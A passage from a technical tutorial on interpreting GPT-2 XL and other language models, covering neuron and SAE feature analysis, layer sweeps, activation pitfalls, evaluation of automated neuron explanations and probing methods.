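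A tool's speed matters more with larger models. *vLLM-Lens* reports being 8 to 44 times as fast as existing alternatives on a single GPU, though it also says that it's less flexible and that a planned version of nnsight will catch up in speed. GPT-2 XL is small enough that a beginner can ignore the difference.

OpenAI's neuron data for GPT-2 XL can make it unnecessary to run the model. For each neuron, it includes an explanation with a score, the top-activating examples, passages from several lower levels of activation, and a completely random sample. The lower levels matter because a neuron that is most active on Christmas carols may also respond, more weakly, to religious music in general. The data also lists the earlier and later neurons most strongly connected to each neuron. Nanda's older website, Neuroscope, shows top-activating examples too, but it's unclear whether it still works,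 so a new project shouldn't depend on it.

### Neurons, MLP output or residual stream

If the MLP in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL detects that a passage is about Christmas and adds this information to the residual stream, a researcher can look for the result in three places.

The first place to read from is the layer's 6,400 neurons. If one of them responds to Christmas, its top-activating examples will show this without further training. But if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each one may look like noise. The neurons of layer 19 may not show the feature either, unless their reading directions happen to pick it up.

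The MLP output combines all 6,400 neurons, so it can contain a feature spread over many of them. It isolates what this layer's MLP has added, so it misses anything that attention or an earlier layer contributed.

The residual stream contains all these contributions together, so it is the safest place to check whether the model represents a property at all. However, a feature found there at layer 24 could have come from layer 18 or layer 3, and reading it takes a probe or an SAE. A sensible order is to find the feature in the stream first, then look in the MLP outputs and neurons for its source.

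Ready-made SAEs work better at some of these points than at others. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues replaced activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP output worsened the predictions less than those for the attention output. In Qwen3-4B, however, the SAEs for MLP outputs in the intermediate layers captured noticeably less of the variation in the activations. If you don't find a feature there, the SAE may have missed it.

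The names of reading points can also mislead. Bloom's layer-10 SAE reads the residual stream just before layer 10. According to Neuronpedia's settings, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small SAEs read it just after the layer they are named for, so OpenAI's layer-9 SAE reads from the same point as Bloom's layer-10 SAE. Neighbouring layers are similar enough that an SAE applied to the wrong one may still give plausible results.

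### Finding the best layer

Testing all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL is rarely necessary. A layer sweep can start coarse and then narrow down:

1. Choose one concept, one reading point and one score, such as how accurately a probe recognises Christmas passages it hasn't seen before.
2. Score layers 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 47. Layer 0 shows how much is possible with very little processing.
3. If layer 24 scores best, try layers 20, 22, 26 and 28, then the immediate neighbours of the best one.
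4. Test the chosen layer once more on a new set of passages.

This procedure tests 13 layers instead of 48. The last step is needed because the highest of 13 scores is partly due to luck. With 500 test passages and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points, so a two-point difference between layers could easily be chance. Since features persist in the residual stream, scores are more likely to plateau over several layers than to peak sharply at one. If layers 20 to 28 all score about the same, any of them will do for detecting the feature, and layer 20 is the best guess at where it first becomes easy to read.

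He and colleagues swept every layer and several token positions to find a direction for refusing requests. At each combination, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, then tested the effect of removing or adding the resulting direction. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the words of a refusal. In Qwen3-1.7B, they chose layer 18 of 28. If a sweep compares SAEs instead, its results depend on the quality of the SAEs as well as on the layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, the residual-stream SAEs preserved predictions well in the first two layers, much worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that.

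Published SAEs are often trained on layers later than the middle third. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4-type models. The reasoning was that a late layer should contain many features without yet being specialised for next-token prediction. That is a reasonable guess, but the existence of an SAE for a layer isn't evidence that the layer is the best one for a particular concept.

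Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose a different layer for each token. For each layer *l*, they calculate

*s*⁽ˡ⁾ = ∇ log *p*(next token) · *h*⁽ˡ⁾

where *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream and the gradient ∇ measures how sensitive the prediction is to each number in it. The score is a rough estimate of how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the stream at that layer were zero. They take the layer with the highest score for each token and train a single SAE on all these selected activations.

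In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, with layers 3 to 11 of 16 to choose from, ScopeSAE produced 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) of the same type at layer 11. GPT-4o also rated a sample of ScopeSAE's features slightly higher for coherence, at 4.44 out of 5 against 4.15. Surprisingly, Llama predicted text better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with its own activations, even though ScopeSAE's reconstruction error was almost twice that of the ordinary SAE (0.24 against 0.13).

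Zeng and colleagues argue that this happens because ScopeSAE discards parts of the activations that don't help with the current prediction. That can be a disadvantage in a feature search, because a model might represent a passage's mood at a token where the mood has no effect on the next word. The paper also rescales the scores so that layers with large gradients aren't chosen too often, but the rescaling it describes can't change which layer has the highest score, because it subtracts the same number from all of a token's scores and divides them all by the same number.

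Ordinary layer sweeps are still useful despite these results. Of 100 features examined, 87 had all their activations in a single layer. So a single layer is usually enough for any one concept, though different concepts may need different layers.

### How much to store

At two bytes per number, one million tokens of GPT-2 XL activations take up:

- 3.2 GB for one layer's residual stream (1,600 numbers per token)
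- 12.8 GB for one layer's neurons (6,400 numbers per token)
- about 154 GB for the residual stream after all 48 layers

A layer sweep needs much less storage if it keeps only one token per passage. The last token is a good choice because only its activations can depend on the whole passage. For 10,000 passages, the activations from all 48 layers take up about 1.5 GB. To collect top-activating examples, it's enough to keep a running list of the top 20 or so for each neuron.

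Training a useful SAE for a smaller model takes tens of millions of tokens, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*. Storing the activations from one layer of GPT-2 XL for 30 million tokens would take 96 GB, though a program can also compute them as needed. Goodfire's project on the far larger Kimi K2 Thinking used 3 billion tokens, and the activations from a single layer took up about 33 TB even after compression.

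### Traps in the data

The first token of a text often has very large activations that have little to do with its meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for 96.7% of the variance in GPT-2 Small's activations. When the first token of each passage was left out, no direction accounted for more than 3.9%. The usual signs are top-activating examples that are all first tokens, and unrelated texts whose first-token activations look almost identical.

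GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a start marker, so the first token is normally part of the text itself. If every test sentence begins with "Christmas", the activations at that word don't reliably show how the model represents Christmas. The simplest solution is to put a few neutral words before each sentence and exclude the first position from the analysis.

In some models, leaving out the first token isn't enough. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the largest direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance without it. For Qwen-Scope, Delisle and Tan instead left out activations more than ten times as long as the median. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, this removed only 0.8% of the activations but reduced the largest direction's share from 99.1% to 2.5%. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, left start, end and padding tokens out of the training data, so what its SAEs show on those tokens isn't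 reliable.

These outliers should be left out of the analysis but kept in the model. When Delisle and Tan fixed GPT-2 Small's dominant direction at its overall average, the prediction error rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they used the average for each token position instead, it stayed at 3.93. The direction matters for prediction, but its useful contribution depends almost entirely on position rather than on the text.

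The residual stream tends to grow with depth because each layer adds to it. If the embedding and every attention and MLP output had the same length and were at right angles, the stream after layer 31 would be √(65/33), or about 1.4, times as long as after layer 15. Real outputs differ in size, so the growth has to be measured. It can make a feature seem to get steadily stronger in later layers, or leave a steering strength that works at layer 16 with almost no effect at layer 31. The model rescales the stream before each attention and MLP step, but recorded activations usually don't include this rescaling. Dividing them by the typical length at each layer makes them easier to compare.

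Small edits can also change the tokens. In GPT-2, " Christmas" with a space in front is a different token from "Christmas" at the start of a text, and a typo or a change of capitals may split a word into pieces. This matters for latent 20,231, for example, which promotes both " circle", which starts a new word, and "brow", which continues "middle" as "middlebrow". The typical symptom is a reading that changes sharply after an edit that shouldn't affect the meaning. In experiments that compare two sentences position by position, one extra token shifts everything after it, so "Needle" in one sentence may line up with "is" in the other. Printing the tokens of both sentences before running anything takes a few seconds and reveals any misalignment.

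The last problem is text unlike what the model or the SAE was trained on. GPT-2 XL was trained mostly on English web pages from before 2019, so it may have no useful representation of a recent event or of text in a less common language. High prediction error on the test passages is a warning sign. Formatting can also mislead. WikiText, a popular collection of Wikipedia articles, surrounds headings with equals signs, so a neuron that seems to detect encyclopaedia articles may only be detecting the equals signs.

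Passage length can have a similar effect. Bloom's SAEs were trained on 128-token passages and OpenAI's GPT-2 Small SAEs on 64-token passages, so neither were trained on long documents. Errors are also hard to compare across lengths. For a public SAE of Pythia-160M, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 2.4% on 128-token passages to 11.9% on 2,049-token ones, almost entirely because the dominant direction made up less of the total in long passages. Outside that direction, the error fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

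## Reading single neurons and testing their explanations

Reading a neuron's top-activating examples often suggests an explanation within a minute or two. This explanation may be wrong, or cover only a small part of what the neuron responds to, so most of the work is testing it.

### Forming a hypothesis and trying to break it

The procedure needs only a collection of text and a way to run new sentences through the model:

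1. Collect the 20 or so passages on which the neuron is most active, and mark the token where the activation peaks. Ignore everything after that token, since the neuron had no access to it.
2. Write down a hypothesis as a rule that another person could apply without asking what it means.
3. Write new texts, some that should activate the neuron and some that shouldn't, and note the prediction for each one before running it.
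4. Run them and compare the activations with the predictions.
5. Revise the rule to fit the failures, then write new texts for the revised rule. The old ones can't test it, because it was designed to fit them.

The texts in step 3 are useful only if they could prove the rule wrong. Suppose a neuron's top-activating examples all mention forks. At least three rules fit, and they lead to different predictions:

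| New text, read at its last word | "Cutlery" | "Forks for eating" | "The word 'fork'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the plate lay a fork | active | active | active |
| Beside the plate lay a spoon | active | silent | silent |
| Where the road split, they stopped at the fork | silent | silent | active |

Most people would think of the first text, but only the other two can distinguish between the rules. If the neuron activates on neither of those two, "forks for eating" is the only rule left.

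An explanation of a neuron can be too broad, such as "cutlery" for one that responds only to forks. It can also be too narrow. A neuron that responds to any kind of fiction is easily mistaken for a romance neuron if most of the fiction in the collection is romance. Testing it on the opening of a crime novel would reveal the mistake.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes these mistakes in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the explanation. Broad explanations tend to have low precision, and narrow ones tend to have low recall. In EleutherAI's example, a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

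A few correct predictions are weak evidence for an explanation. If all 20 new texts activate the neuron as predicted, the true success rate could be as low as about 86% (the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

Replacing earlier tokens one at a time with random ones also helps show which of them matter. For example, a neuron might be active on "le" in "The Space Needle" but inactive when "Space" is replaced. If it stays active when "Need" is replaced, it may only be detecting "Space" followed two tokens later by "le", rather than the landmark. Another test is to give the model only the last few tokens and see how short the text can get before the activation disappears.

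### The rest of the activation range

A rule can fit every top-activating example and still describe little of what a neuron does. In an invented example, a neuron's activation is above 6 on 100 out of a million tokens, and 95 of those 100 are in passages about Christmas. Its activation is between 2 and 4 on another 5,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are in such passages. The top 20 examples would make this look like an almost perfect Christmas neuron, but only 21% of these 5,100 tokens are in passages about Christmas.

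A researcher can catch this by sorting the activations into bands and reading about ten passages from each. A random sample of the whole collection is also useful because it can include Christmas passages on which the neuron does not activate, which never appear in a list sorted by activation.

The Christmas description may still be useful if the neuron activates weakly on unrelated text. Those weak activations may be interference that later layers ignore, like the small overlaps between directions in superposition. But the neuron should be described as "strongly active on Christmas, weakly active on many other things", because it would be false to claim that it responds *only* to Christmas.

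### An illusion in BERT

Top-activating examples can also mislead when they all come from one collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, whose top examples suggested a clear but different explanation in each collection. Among Quora questions, it was most active on ones about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date. In novels, the top sentences had characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

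Pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

In the triangle of French, Christmas and code directions, for example, the second number would look like a Christmas neuron in a collection of English carols and like a French neuron in a collection of French newspapers.

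Bolukbasi and colleagues point to the geometry of BERT's activations. The four collections occupy separate regions of the space, and nearby sentences tend to be alike. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction will therefore have something in common. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (27 out of 33). Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 in 24 sets, and another found 23 in 40.

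The BERT "neurons" are the 768 numbers in the final layer's output, rather than hidden units of an MLP. They are closer to single entries of the residual stream, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. MLP neurons may be less prone to the illusion, because features have some reason to line up with them. The figure of 2.5 patterns may therefore be too high for GPT-2 XL, but the remedy is still to collect top-activating examples from several kinds of text, such as web pages, encyclopaedia articles, novels and code, and compare how high the activations are in each.

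Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, as activation rose in all four collections. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen about once in a hundred million pairs. The words were often ordinary, such as "can" and "is". Counting words this way takes little compute, can be used to check any neuron, and covers the whole activation range.

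### GPT-4 as explainer and simulator

Nobody can read 307,200 neurons by hand. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 explain every one of them in GPT-2 XL, in three steps:

1. GPT-4, as the explainer, sees passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4, as the simulator, sees the explanation and a passage without its activations. It predicts the activation at each token.
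3. A program compares the predicted activations *s* with the real activations *a* and calculates their correlation:

*r* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √(Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²)

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship.

A neuron might be active only on the year 2000 but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". On the four tokens of "between 2000 and 2001", the real activations might be (0, 8, 0, 0) and the predictions (0, 10, 0, 10), which gives a correlation of 0.58. If the text were "between 2000 and now", the predictions would be (0, 10, 0, 0) and the correlation would be 1, even though the explanation is wrong.

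The choice of passages affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random passages may contain no activation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that OpenAI also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

A second score measures whether the explanation captures the activations well enough to preserve the model's predictions. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They compared this with the change when the neuron was fixed at its average:

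ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. This scoring method takes much more computation than correlation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. People also tended to prefer the explanations with higher correlation scores.

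The results were poor for most neurons. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. Scores fell with depth, so middle-layer neurons were generally harder to explain than early ones. Scores also fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. More than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI says that most of these weren't very interesting and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

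Scores were low partly because GPT-4 was a limited explainer. Human explanations were better, and GPT-4's scores improved when it thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the activations. Another reason is that many neurons may have no short explanation. According to the credits of OpenAI's paper, Leo Gao was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad and also discovered a "don't stop" neuron.

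These explanations are worth comparing with a simple alternative. OpenAI tested a lookup table that predicts a neuron's average activation for each token and ignores the context. If the table predicts a middle-layer neuron as well as an abstract-sounding explanation does, there is no evidence yet that the neuron represents anything more than particular words.

OpenAI also looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. The search began with a random direction in layer 10. GPT-4 explained the direction and simulated its activations. The program then kept the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched them better. It repeated these steps with a new explanation each time. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the original neuron scores.

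We would expect this result if features often lie along directions that don't match single neurons. But the comparison is biased toward the directions, because the procedure selects them for their score and doesn't adjust the neurons to fit their explanations. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right.

### An audit of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked how far even OpenAI's best explanations could be trusted. They counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, roughly 0.6% of the total, where OpenAI had said only "over 1,000". They randomly sampled 300 of these neurons.

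For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then recorded whether the neuron was active on them. To find activations that the explanation missed, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the words that activated it fitted the explanation. More than 95% of GPT-3.5's sentences passed a manual check, and the researchers removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

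Average precision was 0.64, so the neuron was silent on about a third of the texts that should have activated it. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the texts that did activate it had nothing to do with the explanation. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Some failures would be hard to guess from the explanations. A neuron explained as "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but also in a sentence about someone opening a bakery. Another, explained as "days of the week", was active on a mention of Wednesday and in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence that seems to begin with that word.

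The audit may be slightly too strict. It counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI's explanations describe what activates a neuron strongly. The "Thursday" failure could also come from the unusual activations at the first token of a text. But neither problem is likely to explain all the errors, and the low precision is especially worrying because it was measured on texts written to fit the explanation.

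All 300 explanations had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the score's correlation with F1 was −0.1, so it was no guide to accuracy. An explanation that scored 0.95 therefore deserves no more confidence than one that scored 0.82. The score could still help separate bad explanations from good ones, since a correlation is usually weaker over such a narrow range than over the full range.

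The years 2000 and 2001 show why. OpenAI's score for a neuron used ten passages, five top-activating and five random. If the neuron responds only to "2000", its top-activating passages will all contain "2000", and the explanation "2000 and 2001" will fit them. The error can show up in the random passages only if at least one contains "2001". If a share *p* of all passages does, the chance of this is

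1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

With one such passage in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. A top-activating passage that mentions both years would also reveal the error. The audit instead samples directly from what the explanation covers. Half of the test texts contain "2001" and none of those activate the neuron, so precision is 0.5.

Many explanations are also too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". One mentions pizza and related food items, which could mean toppings, Italian food or takeaways in general. Another mentions sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", so it is unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a more formal language, such as a programming language. That would work well for a neuron that detects four-digit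 years, but a program that recognises sadness would itself need explaining. For abstract features, it is more practical to add borderline examples to the rule and say whether each one counts.

### From activation to effect

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their explanations suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carried the year, the model should now output 2001.

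They repeated this with groups of neurons on several tasks, including unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and naming capitals. The concepts involved covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. They ranked neurons in three ways, then changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them:

- by how confidently OpenAI's explanations linked them to the concept
- by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test texts
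- at random

Choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as badly as choosing at random. Neurons linked to numbers did better than random ones but still much worse than those chosen by their activations. So looking up GPT-2 XL's "verb" neurons in OpenAI's data would hardly help someone change how the model handles verb tense.

The activation-based ranking shows that the neurons mattered as groups. In the first layer, the top-ranked 20% of neurons (1,280) accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and late layers, the researchers saw an effect only when they changed neurons in several consecutive layers together. They found no task on which changing one neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

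This is evidence against individual concept neurons, but it doesn't rule them out. A neuron could recognise years without helping to calculate the next one, so failure on one task makes an explanation less plausible without refuting it. The tests also covered only a few concepts, none of them as abstract as Christmas or sadness. Still, calling something a "year neuron", meaning that the model uses it to handle years, requires evidence from an experiment of this kind.

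Information about a concept also seems to be spread across many neurons. When the researchers trained a probe on the 16 neurons whose explanations best matched a concept, F1 rose to 0.73. A probe on 16 neurons chosen at random from a layer reached 0.69, so the choice of neurons made little difference once the probe could combine enough of them.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

OpenAI's explanations describe only what activates a neuron. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes the neuron's effect on the model's output. In one example, a feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to explain the feature, which seems to represent expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

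They compare three sources of evidence, each of which a language model turns into a description:

- MaxAct uses top-activating examples, as OpenAI did.
- VocabProj uses the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most, according to the model's weights. Lad and colleagues did much the same with neurons' writing directions to find prediction neurons.
- TokenChange sets the feature to a high value on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' scores change most.

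VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and no text, so it is easy to add to the manual procedure. It should work best in late layers, where neurons affect the next token more directly. A meaningless list of tokens isn't evidence that a neuron in layers 16 to 23 does nothing, because later layers still have to process most of what it writes.

The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model being studied wrote three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. A judge model read the description and had to pick the set written with the described feature amplified. Random guessing would be right a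 third of the time.

Descriptions based on a feature's inputs (MaxAct) did better on the input test, and those based on its outputs (VocabProj and TokenChange) did better on the output test. For MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MaxAct descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, MaxAct descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Combining all three usually gave the best results on both tests.

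The input test is much easier than the audit of OpenAI's explanations because a description only has to be better than nothing to pass. For a fork neuron, "cutlery" would easily pass if two of the five sentences mentioned forks. Many descriptions could therefore be too broad despite the 86% pass rate. The output scores are low enough that even the better methods often failed to describe what a feature does.

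### Agents that run their own tests

The explainers described so far each write one explanation from one set of evidence. *SAGE* (2025) automates the whole loop of testing and revising explanations of SAE latents. One language model proposes several explanations based on top-activating text, and a second writes new texts to test them. A third examines the resulting activations, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation, with the loop repeating until one passes.

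Testing the explanation on texts that weren't in the original evidence is an improvement, but an agent can only catch the mistakes it tests for. If it never tries a sentence about a fork in the road, it can't discover that the latent responds to the word "fork" rather than the utensil. It therefore makes sense to read the agent's test sentences as well as its conclusion.

The best way to check such a system is to give it a problem with a known answer. Atkinson and Feucht describe two such tests. The first used artificial neurons with known descriptions to test MAIA, an earlier agent for image models. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of a method that didn't run repeated tests, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people. In the second, similar test, SASC, a simpler method for text, recovered 88% of the known descriptions, and about 67% when the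 researchers restricted the text it could search or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that SASC's figures are too high, because the text it searched came from the same dataset as the descriptions it had to recover.

### Explaining a direction without examples

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, avoid top-activating examples altogether once they have trained their system. (This is a different Meng from the one who traced facts through GPT-2 XL.) They add a latent's direction to the activations of a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. At each token of a short stretch of the prompt, the new activation is

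*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *n* · *v*

where *v* is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, *n* is the average length of the activations in that stretch, and *α* sets the strength, normally 0.2. The prompt is the same for every latent, so *v* is the only information about which latent to describe. Natural language autoencoders, a related method, describe a whole activation rather than a single latent.

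The main benefit is speed, because the method doesn't require processing a large collection of text for each new SAE. The explanations can also be more exact. Neuronpedia describes one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer produces "forever", the word on which the latent is consistently most active. Adding two directions can combine their meanings. For example, adding a latent for love and enthusiasm to one for coffee produced "love of coffee". The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how well the system usually works.

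A language model scored each new explanation by judging whether it agreed with Neuronpedia's description of the same latent. The best version used Gemma 3 27B at layer 16, with 48,000 training examples. Its explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of latents that met the training data's quality standard, and for 56.1% of those that met a stricter standard. Among 200 latents that met the stricter standard and that the SAE's training method prioritizes, agreement was 80.5%. Without this training, the same model reached at most 2.5%.

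Meng, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions doesn't establish whether an explanation is correct. Those descriptions come from top-activating examples, so SAEVerbalizer can learn their mistakes and get credit for repeating them. "Forever" might also count as a disagreement even though it is the better answer.

The method also worked less well deeper in the model. With 12,000 training examples per layer, agreement under the stricter standard was 49.2% at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, 39.6% at layer 31 (about halfway through), and 20.2% at layer 53. This may be because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words, although each layer also had its own SAE with different latents. Smaller models also did worse. With the same amount of training, the best layer of the 1-billion-parameter version reached 17.1%.

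## Searching for a concept you can label

A search can start from a concept instead of a neuron. The researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, runs both through the model, and looks for activations that differ between the two sets. This is much faster than inspecting neurons one by one. However, it finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, and anything else that separates the two sets will look like the concept.

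### Building the texts

If the Christmas texts are carols and the others are news reports, a neuron for song lyrics will pass as a Christmas neuron. The two sets should therefore match in topic, length and wording. The easiest way is to write pairs, such as "It was Christmas, and the family sat down to dinner" and the same sentence with "Easter". But a neuron that detects only the word "Christmas" would separate this pair too. A harder pair implies the concept without naming it:

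- They carried the tree in from the cold and hung the last glass star. Nobody could sleep.
- They carried the table in from the cold and hung the last wet coat. Nobody could sleep.

Both passages end with the same sentence, so if they have the same number of tokens, any difference at the final full stop must come from the earlier text.

The texts without the concept determine what a search can find. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for politicians. Comparing politicians' names only with other people's names may turn up a neuron for anything political, while comparing them with random tokens may turn up one for people in general. In a search for Christmas, a good mix of texts without the concept would include ones about Easter, birthdays, snow, church music and family dinners.

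Adding texts that contain the concept without a suspected confound, or the confound without the concept, also helps. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models. In statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the true ending is usually also the probable one (a correlation of 0.85 in the largest model), so a detector of probable text would look like a detector of truth. In negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on both kinds together generalised better to other statements. For Christmas, one could add texts about Christmas on a hot beach and snow in February.

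The researcher also has to choose which token's activations to read. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop, because the largest differences between activations at the last word sometimes reflected only what that word was. Gurnee and colleagues often averaged each neuron's activation over the whole passage. Averaging avoids having to guess the right token, but it can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns.

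### Two ways to find a direction

The difference of means needs no training. If *μ*⁺ is the average activation on texts with the concept and *μ*⁻ the average on texts without it, the direction is

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

The researcher needs a threshold to turn the dot product *θ* · *h* for a new activation *h* into a yes or no. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets it halfway between the two averages, while *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) fits it separately by logistic regression.

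A logistic probe learns both the direction *w* and the threshold *b* from the labelled texts:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the text has the concept. Training minimises

−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + *λ*‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe on GPT-2 XL's residual stream could almost always separate 1,000 passages perfectly, even with random labels, because it has 1,600 weights to adjust.

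Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even on perfect data. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, Christmas has the direction (1, 0) and formality has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Formality varies from −1 to 1 both in texts with Christmas and in texts without it, independently of Christmas. Its effects cancel in the averages, so the difference of means is (1, 0), the Christmas direction. But this direction doesn't separate the texts perfectly, because a very formal text without Christmas scores 0.6 and a very casual text with Christmas scores 0.4. Logistic regression tends towards (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to formality. Along this direction, every Christmas text scores 0.8 and every other text scores 0, so the classification is perfect, although the model stores Christmas along a different direction.

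Marks and Tegmark describe this problem and show that it matters in practice. They moved activations along each direction to make the model treat false statements as true, and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (as if the statement were true). In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. Across both models, and for changes from false to true and from true to false, the difference of means did best in 14 of 16 comparisons.

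So the difference of means is better for finding a direction to test or steer with, or when there are few examples. But it depends heavily on good matching. If the Christmas texts above were also more casual by 0.5 on average, the difference of means would become (0.7, −0.4). Pairs prevent this because the subtraction cancels whatever both texts share (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). Logistic regression is better for accurate classification, especially where the classes "are not best separated by their means" (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

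It's worth checking that the result doesn't depend on a few particular texts. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports results from 100 fits of a difference-of-means probe, each on a different random sample of 1,600 sentences.

### Probes that use only a few neurons

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't identify a neuron for a concept such as Christmas. A sparse probe can use only *k* neurons. When *k* = 1, it searches for the single neuron that best matches the concept. The improvement from a larger *k* shows whether the information is spread over several neurons.

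Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. A layer of GPT-2 XL has about 20 million pairs of neurons and 44 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared quicker methods, which first choose *k* neurons and then train a logistic probe on those alone. The table gives average F1 scores on new texts, taking the best layer for each combination of model and feature:

| How the neurons were chosen | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Running time |
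|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.3 s |
| Largest difference of means | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.3 s |
| Largest weights in a full logistic probe | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7.8 s |
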